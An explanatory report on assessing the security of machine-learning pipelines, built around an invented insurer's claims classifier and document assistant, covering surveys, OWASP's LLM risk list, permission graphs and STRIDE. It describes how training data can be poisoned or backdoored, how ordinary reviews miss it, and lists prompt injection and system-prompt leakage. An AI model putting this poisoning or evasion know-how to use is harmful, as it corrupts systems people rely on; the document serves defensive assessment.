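# Security assessment of machine-learning pipelines: training data, training systems, model files and vector databases

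## What a machine-learning pipeline is and how security reviews normally work

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of data stores, code, computers and services that turns data into a deployed model, which is software that sorts, predicts or writes. Unlike other software, a model gets its behaviour from training, a process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the examples in the data. Assessing a pipeline's security means finding out who can read or change each part, what a change would do to the model's behaviour, and whether anyone would notice.

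Practitioners call running these pipelines MLOps, short for machine learning operations, and they divide it into stages in different ways. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists nine stages. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with partner agencies in four countries, lists six, but the order is much the same in both. Data comes in, a training job turns it into files, somebody approves the files, a service runs them, and the cycle repeats with new data.

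The example from here on is an invented insurance company with invented figures. The insurer runs two systems. The first is a claims classifier, which sorts incoming claims into those to pay at once and those that need an investigator. Every week the insurer starts from a base model that anyone can download and retrains it on 2 million records that 40 outside annotators have labelled, 50,000 each. The second is an assistant that answers employees' questions from the company's own documents, using 300,000 passages in one database that all departments share.

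### From raw data to a deployed model

The first stage is data collection. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these pipelines, lists web scraping, programming interfaces, sensors and crowdsourcing among the usual sources; the insurer gets its data from claims forms. Data engineers usually run this stage, which turns raw records into a single dataset in one format, without duplicates or gaps. According to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a team copies the data into local storage, cleans it, converts units and formats, and sometimes adds artificial records, and the data can change at each of these steps.

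Annotators then label each record with the answer that the model should learn to give, in the insurer's case "pay" or "investigate". Annotators are often contractors, and they are easy to overlook, even though a classifier learns to reproduce the labels they attach. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight roles in a secure pipeline, from business stakeholder to security engineer, but annotator is not among them. OpenSSF's table of who works at which stage also omits the role.

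The inputs to training are the labelled dataset, the training code and usually an existing model. The training program runs a batch of records through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Most companies fine-tune a pretrained base model, which means they continue its training on their own, smaller dataset, because training a large model from random weights costs too much. Google describes fine-tuning as leaving most of the weights frozen and updating only the last few computations, though some teams update all the weights. If the insurer uses the method Google describes, most of the weights in its finished classifier come from outside the company.

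Data scientists design this stage and, in a research setting, run it by hand. In a weekly pipeline, an orchestration service runs it under its own account. This service is a program that starts each step when the previous one finishes. The people who can edit its instructions are not always those you would expect from the organisation chart.

Training produces a model artifact, which consists of the weights, a configuration that describes how to arrange them, and sometimes code. A long training run saves several intermediate copies, called checkpoints. The team picks one, usually the latest, and converts it to the format the production system needs.

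The artifact goes into a model registry. *MLHOps* (2023), a paper on machine learning in healthcare, defines the registry as a central repository for trained models, their metadata and their versions. Zhang and colleagues add the model's status, logs and performance figures. Status matters most for security because it marks which version the company may deploy. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a gate at this point, with automated performance tests and a manual review before release. Companies that produce a new version every week probably differ a good deal in how thorough their manual review is.

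MLOps engineers deploy the model. A service loads the approved artifact, takes in claims, and outputs decisions and logs, though smaller models are sometimes built into an application or device instead. The engineers also monitor the deployed model, because it becomes less accurate as conditions change from those in the training data, for example when a new kind of claim or repair method appears. This is called drift. The remedy is to retrain the model, often automatically, with new data triggering ingestion, training, validation and redeployment. Problems in the data can therefore reach the live system without anyone deciding to deploy them.

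### The path for retrieved documents

The insurer's assistant, by contrast, uses a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model has no information about the insurer's leave policy or repair tariffs. The company could fine-tune it on those documents, but retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is more common. When an employee asks a question, a RAG system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the language model along with the question.

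To prepare the documents, a program cuts each one into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs, each of which the system will retrieve as a unit. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The program stores the lists in a vector database, normally next to the text they came from.

When a user asks a question, the system turns it into an embedding too, and the database returns the k chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, where the developer chooses k. This is called top-k similarity search. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. A question about a roof torn off by a storm might become (0.9, 0.1), a chunk on storm damage (0.8, 0.2), a chunk on cracked windscreens (0.3, 0.7) and a chunk on parental leave (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distances from the question to the chunks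 are about 0.14, 0.85 and 1.13, so with k set to 2 the database returns the chunks on storm damage and windscreens. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, many systems compare angles instead of distances, and large databases use shortcuts that find nearly the closest chunks without checking every one.

The search in the example returns the windscreen chunk even though it is unhelpful, because a top-k search returns k results however distant they are, unless the developer sets a cut-off. Closeness in meaning also does not show whether a passage is true or whether the person asking is allowed to see it, so someone has to build those checks separately. If k were 5, the language model would receive only five of the insurer's 300,000 chunks, so whoever wrote those five would have a large influence on the answer.

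It is less clear who runs this path than who runs the training stages. Google observes that even within one organisation different teams usually train models and build applications, and the vector database tends to belong to the application builders. OpenSSF designed its nine stages with classic machine learning in mind, and they do not include the vector database. The documents come from many sources, in the insurer's case from every department. A change also takes effect faster here than in the classifier. A false record in the training data has no effect until the next weekly run, while a false document can appear in answers as soon as the system has embedded it.

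### What a standard review consists of

Security teams have reviewed other kinds of systems for decades, and their methods are well developed. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes examination (reading documents, settings and logs), testing (trying things on the live system) and interviews. A standard review today combines these methods in six activities.

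Teams do threat modelling on paper, ideally before the system is built. They draw the components and the data that passes between them, then work out what an attacker could do at each point. Many teams use the STRIDE checklist, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Zhang and colleagues apply it to machine learning. Threat modelling finds design flaws, such as a service that carries out requests from any caller on the internal network.

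In a code review, a second programmer or an analysis tool checks the source code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Common examples are a password left in a file and form input that passes unchecked into a database command.

A vulnerability scanner identifies the operating systems and major applications on each machine and compares them with a database of known weaknesses. According to NIST, scanners are good at finding outdated software versions, missing patches and faulty settings. They can find only weaknesses that are already in the database.

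An access review compares accounts and their permissions with what people's jobs require. It can find, for example, an account that belongs to a former employee, or an analyst who still has administrator rights from an old project.

In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its systems. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. Penetration tests are particularly good at finding chains of small weaknesses that are harmless in isolation but together let an outsider reach something valuable. The tests are limited by time, since testers usually have only a week or two and attackers can take as long as they like.

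Companies use supplier questionnaires to cover what they cannot inspect for themselves. The supplier answers questions about encryption, staff vetting, certificates and past incidents. The company relies mostly on these answers to find suppliers whose practices fall below its own.

NIST warns that no one technique gives a complete picture, and that testing is less likely than examination to catch weaknesses in policy and configuration, so reviews use a mix of techniques. But all six activities assume that a system's behaviour comes from code and settings that people wrote and others can read, an assumption that is reasonable for most software.

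### Where machine learning strains the review

A pipeline consists mostly of ordinary servers, accounts, code and suppliers, so all six activities are worth doing on it. Google assumes that access control, network security and vulnerability management are already in place before it addresses anything specific to machine learning. Three properties make a pipeline harder to review because the assumption about readable code and settings does not cover them.

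Models learn their decision logic from data, as NSA points out, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Suppose one of the insurer's annotators marks every claim from a friend's repair garage as "pay". The next classifier may well learn to pay that garage. This is data poisoning, which means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The usual security checks would miss it, even though their findings are correct. The code reviewer finds nothing wrong because the code hasn't changed, the scanner reports that the servers are patched, and the access review shows that the annotator has exactly the permission the job requires.

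Ordinary software has a similar problem. If the insurer used a table of rules to decide which claims to pay, anyone who could edit the table could add a rule that favored the garage. But an auditor can read the table and ask why one garage has its own rule.

Nobody can do that with a trained model. Google calls models "not easily inspectable" and blames the number of weights and the binary formats that hold them. Both make inspection harder, but perhaps the main obstacle is how a model stores what it has learned. An engineer can print out every weight in the insurer's classifier, but no single weight represents the garage, because the preference is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Some tools try to explain a model's decisions, but OpenSSF judged in 2025 that they were still limited in their ability to reveal subtle manipulation or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour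 that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour, which is a weaker check than it sounds. Data scientists normally hold back a random part of the dataset and measure the model's accuracy on it. At the insurer, the same 40 annotators labelled these test records, so a classifier that favours the garage may even score slightly higher because of that bias. The test would miss a backdoor unless a test record happened to contain the trigger.

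Frequent retraining makes this worse. OpenSSF notes that the pace of updates limits how much manual security review is feasible. The insurer, for example, puts about 52 different classifiers into service between annual penetration tests. File-integrity checking, which NIST includes among its review techniques, compares a file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with a stored value and reports any difference. This can show that nobody altered Monday's model after its approval, but because every new model differs from the last, it can't show whether Monday's model differs from last Monday's in the way it should.

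The remaining property is that a model file may contain executable code. According to Google, some formats store the model's code in the same file as the weights, and the software that runs the model interprets that code. On its own, this is the most familiar of the difficulties, because security teams have known since the days of office macros that a document can contain a program. The old precautions still apply once a team knows that a model file can contain one too, but often the team does not know. The insurer's base model, for example, was a file of "weights" that a data scientist downloaded from a public website. Because the company did not buy the model, nobody there had a reason to send a supplier questionnaire.

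## Why most security teams lack a method for these pipelines

The insurer's security team has reviewed servers, accounts and suppliers for years, but nobody has asked it to review a training run. Surveys of practitioners suggest that most companies are in a similar position, but these surveys are small or come from security vendors, who ask about "AI" in general. They are better evidence of missing skills and unclear responsibilities than of the state of training pipelines.

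### What practitioners have reported

A Microsoft team asked 28 organisations how they protect their models, and later studies build on these interviews. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports the interviews and takes its title from the field that studies attacks on learned models and defences against them. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, so the sample probably leaned towards organisations that take security seriously.

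Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, perhaps because it includes the three government bodies that did not give a usable answer. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried mostly about phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic".

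The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers were data poisoning and six were model theft. Nobody chose an attack through the supply chain or software dependencies, although 26 of the 28 organisations built their models on other people's frameworks or cloud services. Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine-learning libraries had already been tested against such attacks, because large companies had released them.

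Franziska Boenisch and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that their awareness of security was low overall. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of participants in that survey as 83 and reports a larger survey of its own. Grosse and colleagues collected 139 anonymous questionnaires, mostly through their own contacts and online communities for people who work with machine learning. The respondents were mainly engineers, researchers and data scientists, and only five were auditors. As a check, the questionnaire included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

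*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent academic study and the smallest, with a survey of 12 professionals. Some were recruited at a conference in 2023, so the answers may be much older than the paper. (The paper gives Boenisch's sample as 72, not 83.) Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no measurable difference. With 12 participants this is weak evidence at most, but it would help explain why data scientists do not ask for a security review themselves.

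Pentera (2026), which sells automated penetration testing, commissioned a much larger survey. In December 2025, 300 security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees responded. Asked to choose their two biggest barriers to securing their "AI ecosystem", 30% included testing methodologies that are still unclear. The problem may be more common than that, since they could pick only two.

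But "AI ecosystem" can mean anything from employees using a public chatbot to models that the company trains itself. Pentera also asked which AI-related attacks the companies' testers try. The options were AI-written phishing, manipulation of a language model through its input, misuse of AI accounts with too many permissions, and staff use of unapproved tools. Altered training data and tampered model files were not on the list, so a security chief could truthfully select all four options even if nobody had ever tested the company's training pipeline.

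The figure of 28% of organisations having assessed their AI comes from another vendor, SandboxAQ (2025). GLG Insights surveyed 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU in April 2025, so 28% is about 29 people. SandboxAQ's press release calls this "a full AI-specific security assessment" but does not give the survey question. The claim also changes as people repeat it. In *AI is here, security still isn't*, the company's head of cybersecurity told Help Net Security that fewer than 30% had assessed the risk of their AI deployments, which requires much less than a full assessment. In December 2025, when SandboxAQ launched a product for finding and checking AI systems, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 72% had never completed a full assessment. That 72% might well include a company that had carefully assessed four of its five models.

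### Responsibility, skills, tools and incidents

The surveys point to several causes, and a company can fix one and still have the others.

One reason is that responsibility for these pipelines is often divided. At the insurer, separate teams run training, the registry and the vector database, while the security team commissions the penetration test and tells the testers about the systems it knows of. In Pentera's survey, 56% of respondents said several teams share responsibility for AI security, 20% said it belongs to the security team alone, and 16% said it belongs to IT or infrastructure. The problem is that knowledge is split too, not the sharing itself, which is also usual for cloud servers. The data scientists understand that the annotators' labels decide which claims the classifier pays, and the security team understands how people misuse legitimate accounts. Foreseeing that an annotator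 might favour a friend's garage requires both kinds of knowledge, and nobody at the insurer is responsible for combining them.

Even if a company gives the job to one person, it may struggle to find someone qualified. Of Grosse's respondents, 82% said they knew machine learning, about a third said they knew security, and 17% said they knew both as well as adversarial machine learning. Half of the executives in Pentera's survey named a lack of internal expertise as one of their two main barriers, while 17% named budget. The shortage seems to begin in training. Kakkad and colleagues also questioned 15 students, nearly all of whom had taken part in capture-the-flag contests, the hacking exercises through which many security people learn their trade. Nine had learned about attacks on websites that way, and one had learned about attacks on machine learning.

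Tools are scarce for a more technical reason. A vulnerability scanner works because thousands of companies run the same software, so one entry in a database of weaknesses serves them all. A classifier that has learned from bad labels at one insurer is unique to that insurer, so no database has an entry for it. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed some tools that attack a model to see how it responds, but hardly any that examine machine-learning code for weaknesses before it runs. They also found that security analysts could not see what was happening in machine-learning systems.

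Pentera's figures suggest that companies mostly rely on security tools they already own. Three quarters protect their AI with general tools for endpoints, cloud services or applications, while 11% have tools made for AI. A third selected the survey option for no technical controls at all. Since 75% and 33% add up to more than 100%, at least 8% must have selected both answers, which suggests that some were unsure whether a general tool counts as protection for AI.

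The last cause is that few incidents involving these pipelines are publicly known. The secure-development process that most large software companies follow grew out of the response to a worm called Code Red. It spread in July 2001 through a mistake in a single line of Microsoft's web server code. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft stopped developing new software six months later, spent two months fixing known flaws, and developed a systematic process from that work. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and its successor. All 28 organisations in the interviews knew this secure-development process.

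The machine-learning incident people remembered was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that Tay was why so many organisations ranked poisoning first. The incident embarrassed Microsoft but gave an insurance company, for example, no particular reason to review its own training data.

Grosse and colleagues looked for incidents that never reach the press. Of their 139 respondents, 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Asked what had happened, six described data breaches and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency. Nine replies were blank or too vague to interpret. Only five described attacks on machine learning itself. Three of these involved inputs that caused a trained model to make mistakes, and two of those three respondents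 doubted that anyone had done it on purpose.

The remaining two were about poisoning. In one, which closely resembles the insurer's situation, employees of a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

### What the published frameworks supply

Since 2020 the catalogues of attacks have improved more than the tests. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a searchable collection of attacks on machine learning, modelled on ATT&CK, in which the US research organisation MITRE records how attackers break into ordinary systems. MITRE now maintains one, called ATLAS. NIST has published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access and lists known countermeasures. Both are useful for threat modelling, because a team that has never heard of backdoors will not include them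 in its threat model. But the insurer cannot use either one to find out whether its own classifier has a backdoor.

NIST's control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, may be closer to what auditors are used to. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, including one for organisations that fine-tune predictive models, which would fit the claims classifier. The NSA's guidance on data security covers only the data, not the whole pipeline. Management standards are further removed from testing. OWASP's *General controls* notes that ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not discuss how to train a model, trace its data or track its versions.

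The list that most application-security teams have already met comes from the same organisation, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. In August 2026 OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM stands for large language model). It therefore covers the insurer's assistant, while the claims classifier is strictly outside its scope. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, gives the ranks in both editions:

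| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text given to the model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or file from outside is unsafe |
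| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Manipulated data gives the model flaws, biases or a backdoor |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or interrupts the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong but believable output influences a decision |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | Users obtain instructions or other text meant only for the model |
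| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers manipulate retrieval or reach badly separated data |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents for this edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and automatic classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote still makes up three quarters of the ranking, and the incident data makes up one quarter.

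The most useful difference between the vote and the incident data was over prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that it would not have reached the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks end up in a public database. That may well be true, but the low count doesn't confirm it, because there would also be few records if hardly anyone attempted the attack. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, while the incident data put it near the top. Much misinformation involves no attacker, so a security team should not treat the incident ranking as a ranking of attacks.

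The incident data are even less informative about training pipelines. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so that other users can protect themselves. If an annotator corrupts the insurer's labels, no other company needs a patch, and the insurer would probably rather not disclose it. Supply chain and poisoning each dropped one place in 2026 because excessive agency overtook them, which does not mean that either has become rarer.

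The new edition also has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The mapping will save compliance teams a lot of work, but it won't help testers much because it only points them to another description of the same risk.

OWASP has started on the tests themselves in its AI Testing Guide, whose first version appeared in November 2025. The tests cover a good part of the insurer's problem, including supply-chain tampering, exposure of training data and poisoning during fine-tuning. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. At least one test has a clear condition for failure. According to Practical DevSecOps, a training company, the tester looks for particular tokens in the model's output, and if they appear, the model has leaked its training data. If they do not appear,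 the tester learns much less, because the model might still reveal them in response to other questions.

### From a listed risk to a test

The difference between a risk catalogue and a test is easiest to see in a single entry. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* counts manipulated training data and manipulated embedding data as poisoning, so it also covers the vector database. A reviewer at the insurer could copy the entry into a spreadsheet and write "medium risk" beside it without testing anything, and many reviews probably go little further.

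To test for it, the insurer has to decide who the attacker is, how much the attacker changes and what result counts as a failure. Suppose it makes a separate copy of the pipeline and lets one annotator's account mark 500 claims from a single garage as "pay", whatever their merits. That is 1% of the account's 50,000 records and 0.025% of the whole dataset. The copy then retrains the classifier in its usual weekly run. The insurer fails the test if neither its data checks nor its manual review stops the new model before the registry marks it as approved.

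The catalogue entry doesn't specify any of these choices, and each is debatable. A company that passes with 500 altered records might not pass with 50. The test also checks whether the company notices the change, but it could instead have checked whether the classifier now approves payments to the garage more often. These criteria can give opposite results, for instance if nobody notices the bad labels but there are too few to affect the model. A security team that has never worked with data scientists will find it hard to choose sensibly between these criteria, so the lack of skills matters even where good catalogues exist.

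### The case for conventional controls first

Some practitioners would tell the insurer not to bother with such a test yet. They argue that ordinary attacks are more common, that security teams have limited time, and that attackers usually need an ordinary break-in before they can reach a pipeline.

The surveys give this view a fair amount of support. When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges in AI, respondents mentioned ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times, even though the researchers were interested in the attacks. In a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) ran with Google Cloud, 52% named exposure of sensitive data as their main risk, far more than named threats specific to AI (Google Cloud, *The State of AI Security & Governance*, 2025). Among the companies in Pentera's survey that reported a break-in,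 about 60% said it had affected endpoints such as laptops, and a similar share said web-facing systems, but only 18% said their AI. Two of Kakkad's 12 professionals thought companies could avoid attacks on their models through basic security hygiene.

The most common reason Grosse's respondents gave for dismissing poisoning, in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not reach their training data. If that is so, access control already provides most of the defence against poisoning, and a company that improves it protects both its model and its customer records.

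This is sound advice about what to do first. If everyone at the insurer shares one password for the training server, a poisoning test is a waste of money. But it is a weaker argument against ever developing a special method, partly because a company that cannot detect poisoning will not report any, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how common poisoning is, and people who warn of a hidden epidemic are guessing just as much as people who call the threat theoretical.

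The argument from access in the 14 replies holds only if the attacker is an outsider, but the clearest case of poisoning in the same survey involved people whose job was to label the data. The insurer has 40 such people, all employed elsewhere. Better access control would keep out former annotators and thieves with stolen passwords, but it would not stop a current annotator from favouring the garage. The insurer therefore also needs to check the labels themselves or what the model learns from them.

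To put conventional controls first, a security team must also know where to apply them. None of the executives in Pentera's survey claimed full visibility of the AI systems their company uses. Two thirds said their view was limited, and nearly all the others expected to find systems that nobody had approved. At the insurer, the server that retrains the classifier every week may be missing from the vulnerability scanner's target list.

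## Setting the scope: inventory, data flows and effective permissions

Before anyone tests a system, the assessor lists the parts of the pipeline, diagrams how data moves between them, marks where control passes from one party to another, lists who might attack and from where, and records the harm that could follow. Each step produces a document needed for the next.

### Inventory and data flows

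The inventory has one row for every dataset, job, model artifact, registry and vector-database collection, with its owner, its location and the accounts that read or write it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assets of a machine-learning system into five layers: data, software, storage, system (the servers) and network. The data layer covers passwords, keys and source code as well as datasets and models, and the storage layer covers the databases and files that hold them. Separating data from storage is useful because the same data is often stored in several places. The insurer's labelled claims are in the main data store, but there may also be copies on the training server and in a file that an analyst saved to make a chart. An attacker who wants to read the claims can use any copy, but one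 who wants to change the classifier needs the copy that the training job loads.

An inventory of only servers and databases would leave out the labelling tools, job schedulers, prompt templates and notebooks that *Towards Secure MLOps* includes. Prompt templates give a language model its instructions, and notebooks are documents in which analysts write code and run it piece by piece. According to the survey, notebooks often have broad permissions. Small pieces of processing code belong in the inventory too. Zhang and colleagues inventoried a system that detects pedestrians in camera images, and their template led them to include an algorithm that generates training labels without human annotators, which they thought a team might otherwise overlook. The insurer's equivalent could be a script that selects which claims go to the annotators.

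Interviews are not enough, because people remember the systems they use every day better than those that run by themselves. In *AI System Intrusion Methodology*, the penetration tester Jules Bader looks for machine-learning assets in code repositories, configuration files, build logs and cloud storage. An assessor can run the same search with the company's permission and compare the results with what the teams reported. At the insurer, the search might turn up a second training job that a data scientist set up for an experiment and never switched off.

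The next document is a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes its basic form, which has four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows that connect them. For the claims classifier, the external entities are the claimants, the annotators and the website that publishes the base model. The processes clean the claims, train the model and serve it, and the data stores hold the claims, the code and the finished models.

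Feedback loops are easy to forget in a data-flow diagram. If the labelling tool shows annotators the current classifier's decision on a claim, some will probably agree with it out of habit, and its mistakes will enter the next training set. The diagram then needs an arrow from the classifier back to the labels.

The assessor then marks every trust boundary, a point where data passes from one party's control to another's. The classifier has at least three, since claims arrive from the public, labels come from outside annotators, and the base model comes from a website. In the assistant, each department's documents cross a boundary when they enter the shared database, although they never leave the company. The assessor lists each crossing and the check made there. For the labels, the insurer might have to write that a program checks that each one is "pay" or "investigate", but nobody checks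 whether it is right.

### Attacker positions and harms

An attacker position is the access someone has at the start of an attack. Six positions cover most of the attacks the insurer could face. The last involves a tenant, meaning a customer, department or user group whose data the company must keep separate from other tenants' data in a shared system.

| Position | Who this is at the insurer | Access at the start |
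|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Anyone on the internet | Public websites, and any password that has leaked |
| Contributor of public data | A claimant, a repair garage or the publisher of the base model | Can supply records or files but cannot see the pipeline |
| Annotator | One of the 40 people who label claims | Reads and labels 50,000 records |
| Data scientist | An employee who builds models | Reads datasets, edits training code and starts jobs |
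| Compromised job | A scheduled program that runs an attacker's code | Everything the job's own account may do |
| Other tenant | An employee in another department | Asks the assistant questions and adds documents |

It is better for an assessment to record what each attacker can read and write, and to treat what the attacker knows separately. Researchers often classify attackers by their knowledge. In the scheme that Foundjem and colleagues use, a black-box attacker can only send inputs to a model and observe the outputs, while a white-box attacker knows the model's design and can reach the model or its training data. An annotator does not fit on this scale, because annotators can change the training data without knowing anything about the model.

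Outside attackers can also gain access to a company's training jobs without breaking into the company. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes an incident in which outsiders published a malicious package that posed as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Many users' machines installed it during routine updates, and it sent system information and login keys to the attackers. Any training job that installed the package was compromised.

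The inventory now gets two more columns, one for the harm from reading each asset and one for the harm from changing it. Part of the insurer's version might look like this:

| Asset | Harm from reading it | Harm from changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims records | Exposes customers' medical and financial details | The classifier learns from claims that never happened |
| Labels | Shows which kinds of claim get investigated | The classifier learns to pay a chosen garage |
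| Held-back test records | Helps an attacker prepare bad data that will pass the accuracy test | A faulty model passes the test |
| Base model | None, since anyone can download it | Every later classifier may inherit the change |
| Training code | Reveals the checks, and sometimes passwords | The attacker's code runs with the job's permissions |
| Model registry | Lets an attacker copy the classifier and look for false claims it would pay | The wrong model goes into service |
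| Vector database | Exposes passages from every department | The assistant gives false answers |

Companies commonly label their data by how secret it is. Under such a scheme, the insurer would mark the base model as public and protect it less than almost anything else, even though a change to this file could affect every classifier from then on.

### Effective permissions as paths

An access list shows which accounts have direct permission on one store, but the assessor needs to know each account's effective permission, which is everything it can do directly or through other accounts, jobs and services it can control. Working this out is a reachability problem, like finding whether a series of roads connects two towns.

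Every account, role, job and store is a node in a directed graph, where a role is a set of permissions that people or programs can take on. An edge a → b means that a can control or write to b. T is the set of training inputs, which at the insurer are the labelled claims, the training code, its configuration and the base model file. Account a can change the model if there is a path a → … → t to any t in T.

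One of the insurer's paths starts with an analyst in the claims department:

analyst → notebook role → training job → job role → data store

The analyst works in a notebook that runs under the notebook role. This role may start training jobs so that analysts can try out ideas. Training jobs run under the job role, which may write to the data store because the weekly run saves its cleaned records there. Each permission has a good reason, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would probably approve them all. Together they allow the analyst to start a job that rewrites the labels of any claim.

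The data store's access list does not show the analyst. It might have three entries: a group of four data engineers, the labelling tool's role and the job role. To find out who can act through the two roles, the assessor starts from the training inputs and works backwards, marking every node with an edge into the data store, then every node with an edge into those, until no new nodes appear. The search is quick even in a large company because a computer needs to look at each edge only once, but collecting the edges is slow.

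At the insurer, the search finds 40 annotators who can alter the training data through the labelling tool and 25 analysts who can alter it through the job role. Together with the four people on the access list, that makes 69. An annotator can change only the 50,000 records that the tool assigns, or 2.5% of the dataset, while an analyst who uses the job role can change all 2 million. Each edge therefore needs a note of its limits, because a limit early in a path applies to everything after it.

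Deciding what counts as an edge takes judgment. Permission to start a training job gives control over the job only if the person can also choose its code or settings. If the notebook role could only start the approved weekly run, the analyst could trigger it early but could not make it rewrite labels. An analyst who cannot start jobs but can edit the script that the weekly job runs controls the job, even though the analyst does not appear in the job scheduler's settings.

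The insurer could close the path above by giving jobs started from notebooks a separate role that can read claims but not overwrite them. But if the analysts can also edit the weekly script, they can still reach the data store through it, so the assessor has to repeat the search after every fix.

Chains like this have worked in practice. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes an exercise on Microsoft's Azure machine-learning service in which testers playing the attackers began with an ordinary user's stolen credentials. They gained administrator access, corrupted the output of models and copied sensitive training data. One exercise cannot show how common such chains are. A graph drawn from settings leaves out the paths opened by leaked passwords and unpatched servers, and it may include a path that a manual approval would interrupt. The assessor therefore has to try the important paths on the training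 environment itself.

### STRIDE applied to a pipeline

The graph covers what accounts can control. To find other problems, such as missing logs or a training run that someone can block, a team can go through the data-flow diagram with the STRIDE checklist. *TRACE* (2026) explains that each of STRIDE's six categories violates a property that a secure system should have. Spoofing violates authentication, tampering violates integrity, and repudiation violates the ability to prove who did what. Information disclosure violates confidentiality, denial of service violates availability, and elevation of privilege violates authorisation.

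*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets out the usual protocol. For each element of the diagram, the team goes through the threat categories that apply, rates each threat by impact and likelihood, then plans countermeasures and records the remaining risk. On the insurer's data store, for instance, tampering means a false label. Repudiation is also possible, because the labelling tool writes under its own role and the store's log therefore names the tool, not the annotator. Unless the tool keeps a separate log, an annotator can deny having changed anything.

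Zhang and colleagues' SecMLOps framework applies STRIDE to the pedestrian detector. Their diagram has 16 elements, consisting of two external entities (the sources of images and of pretrained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. Combining these elements with the six STRIDE categories gives a matrix of 96 cells. Each cell has a letter for the threat's likelihood and a colour for its impact. The ratings came from discussions in which a security engineer judged likelihood, an architect judged the effect on the system and an operations engineer estimated the practical consequences.

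Six of the matrix's 96 cells have a high likelihood, and five of those concern images entering the system. This seems sensible, since the images come from outside. The categories overlap, though. Poisoned images appear under both spoofing and tampering, so two teams could easily file the same attack in different cells. Every cell also has a rating, although under the protocol in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* some categories should not apply to some elements. A matrix with fewer cells might be more useful to a busy team.

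Zhang and colleagues derived ten security controls from the matrix, then ran experiments on CityPersons, a public set of street photographs from 27 German cities. They trained on 2,975 images and validated on 500. The poisoning attack made about 10% of the pedestrian labels point to something else, such as a tree or a streetlight. Two other attacks altered images slightly after training to cause the detector to make mistakes. The researchers measured the share of pedestrians that the detector missed, averaged over nine settings that allow different numbers of false alarms.

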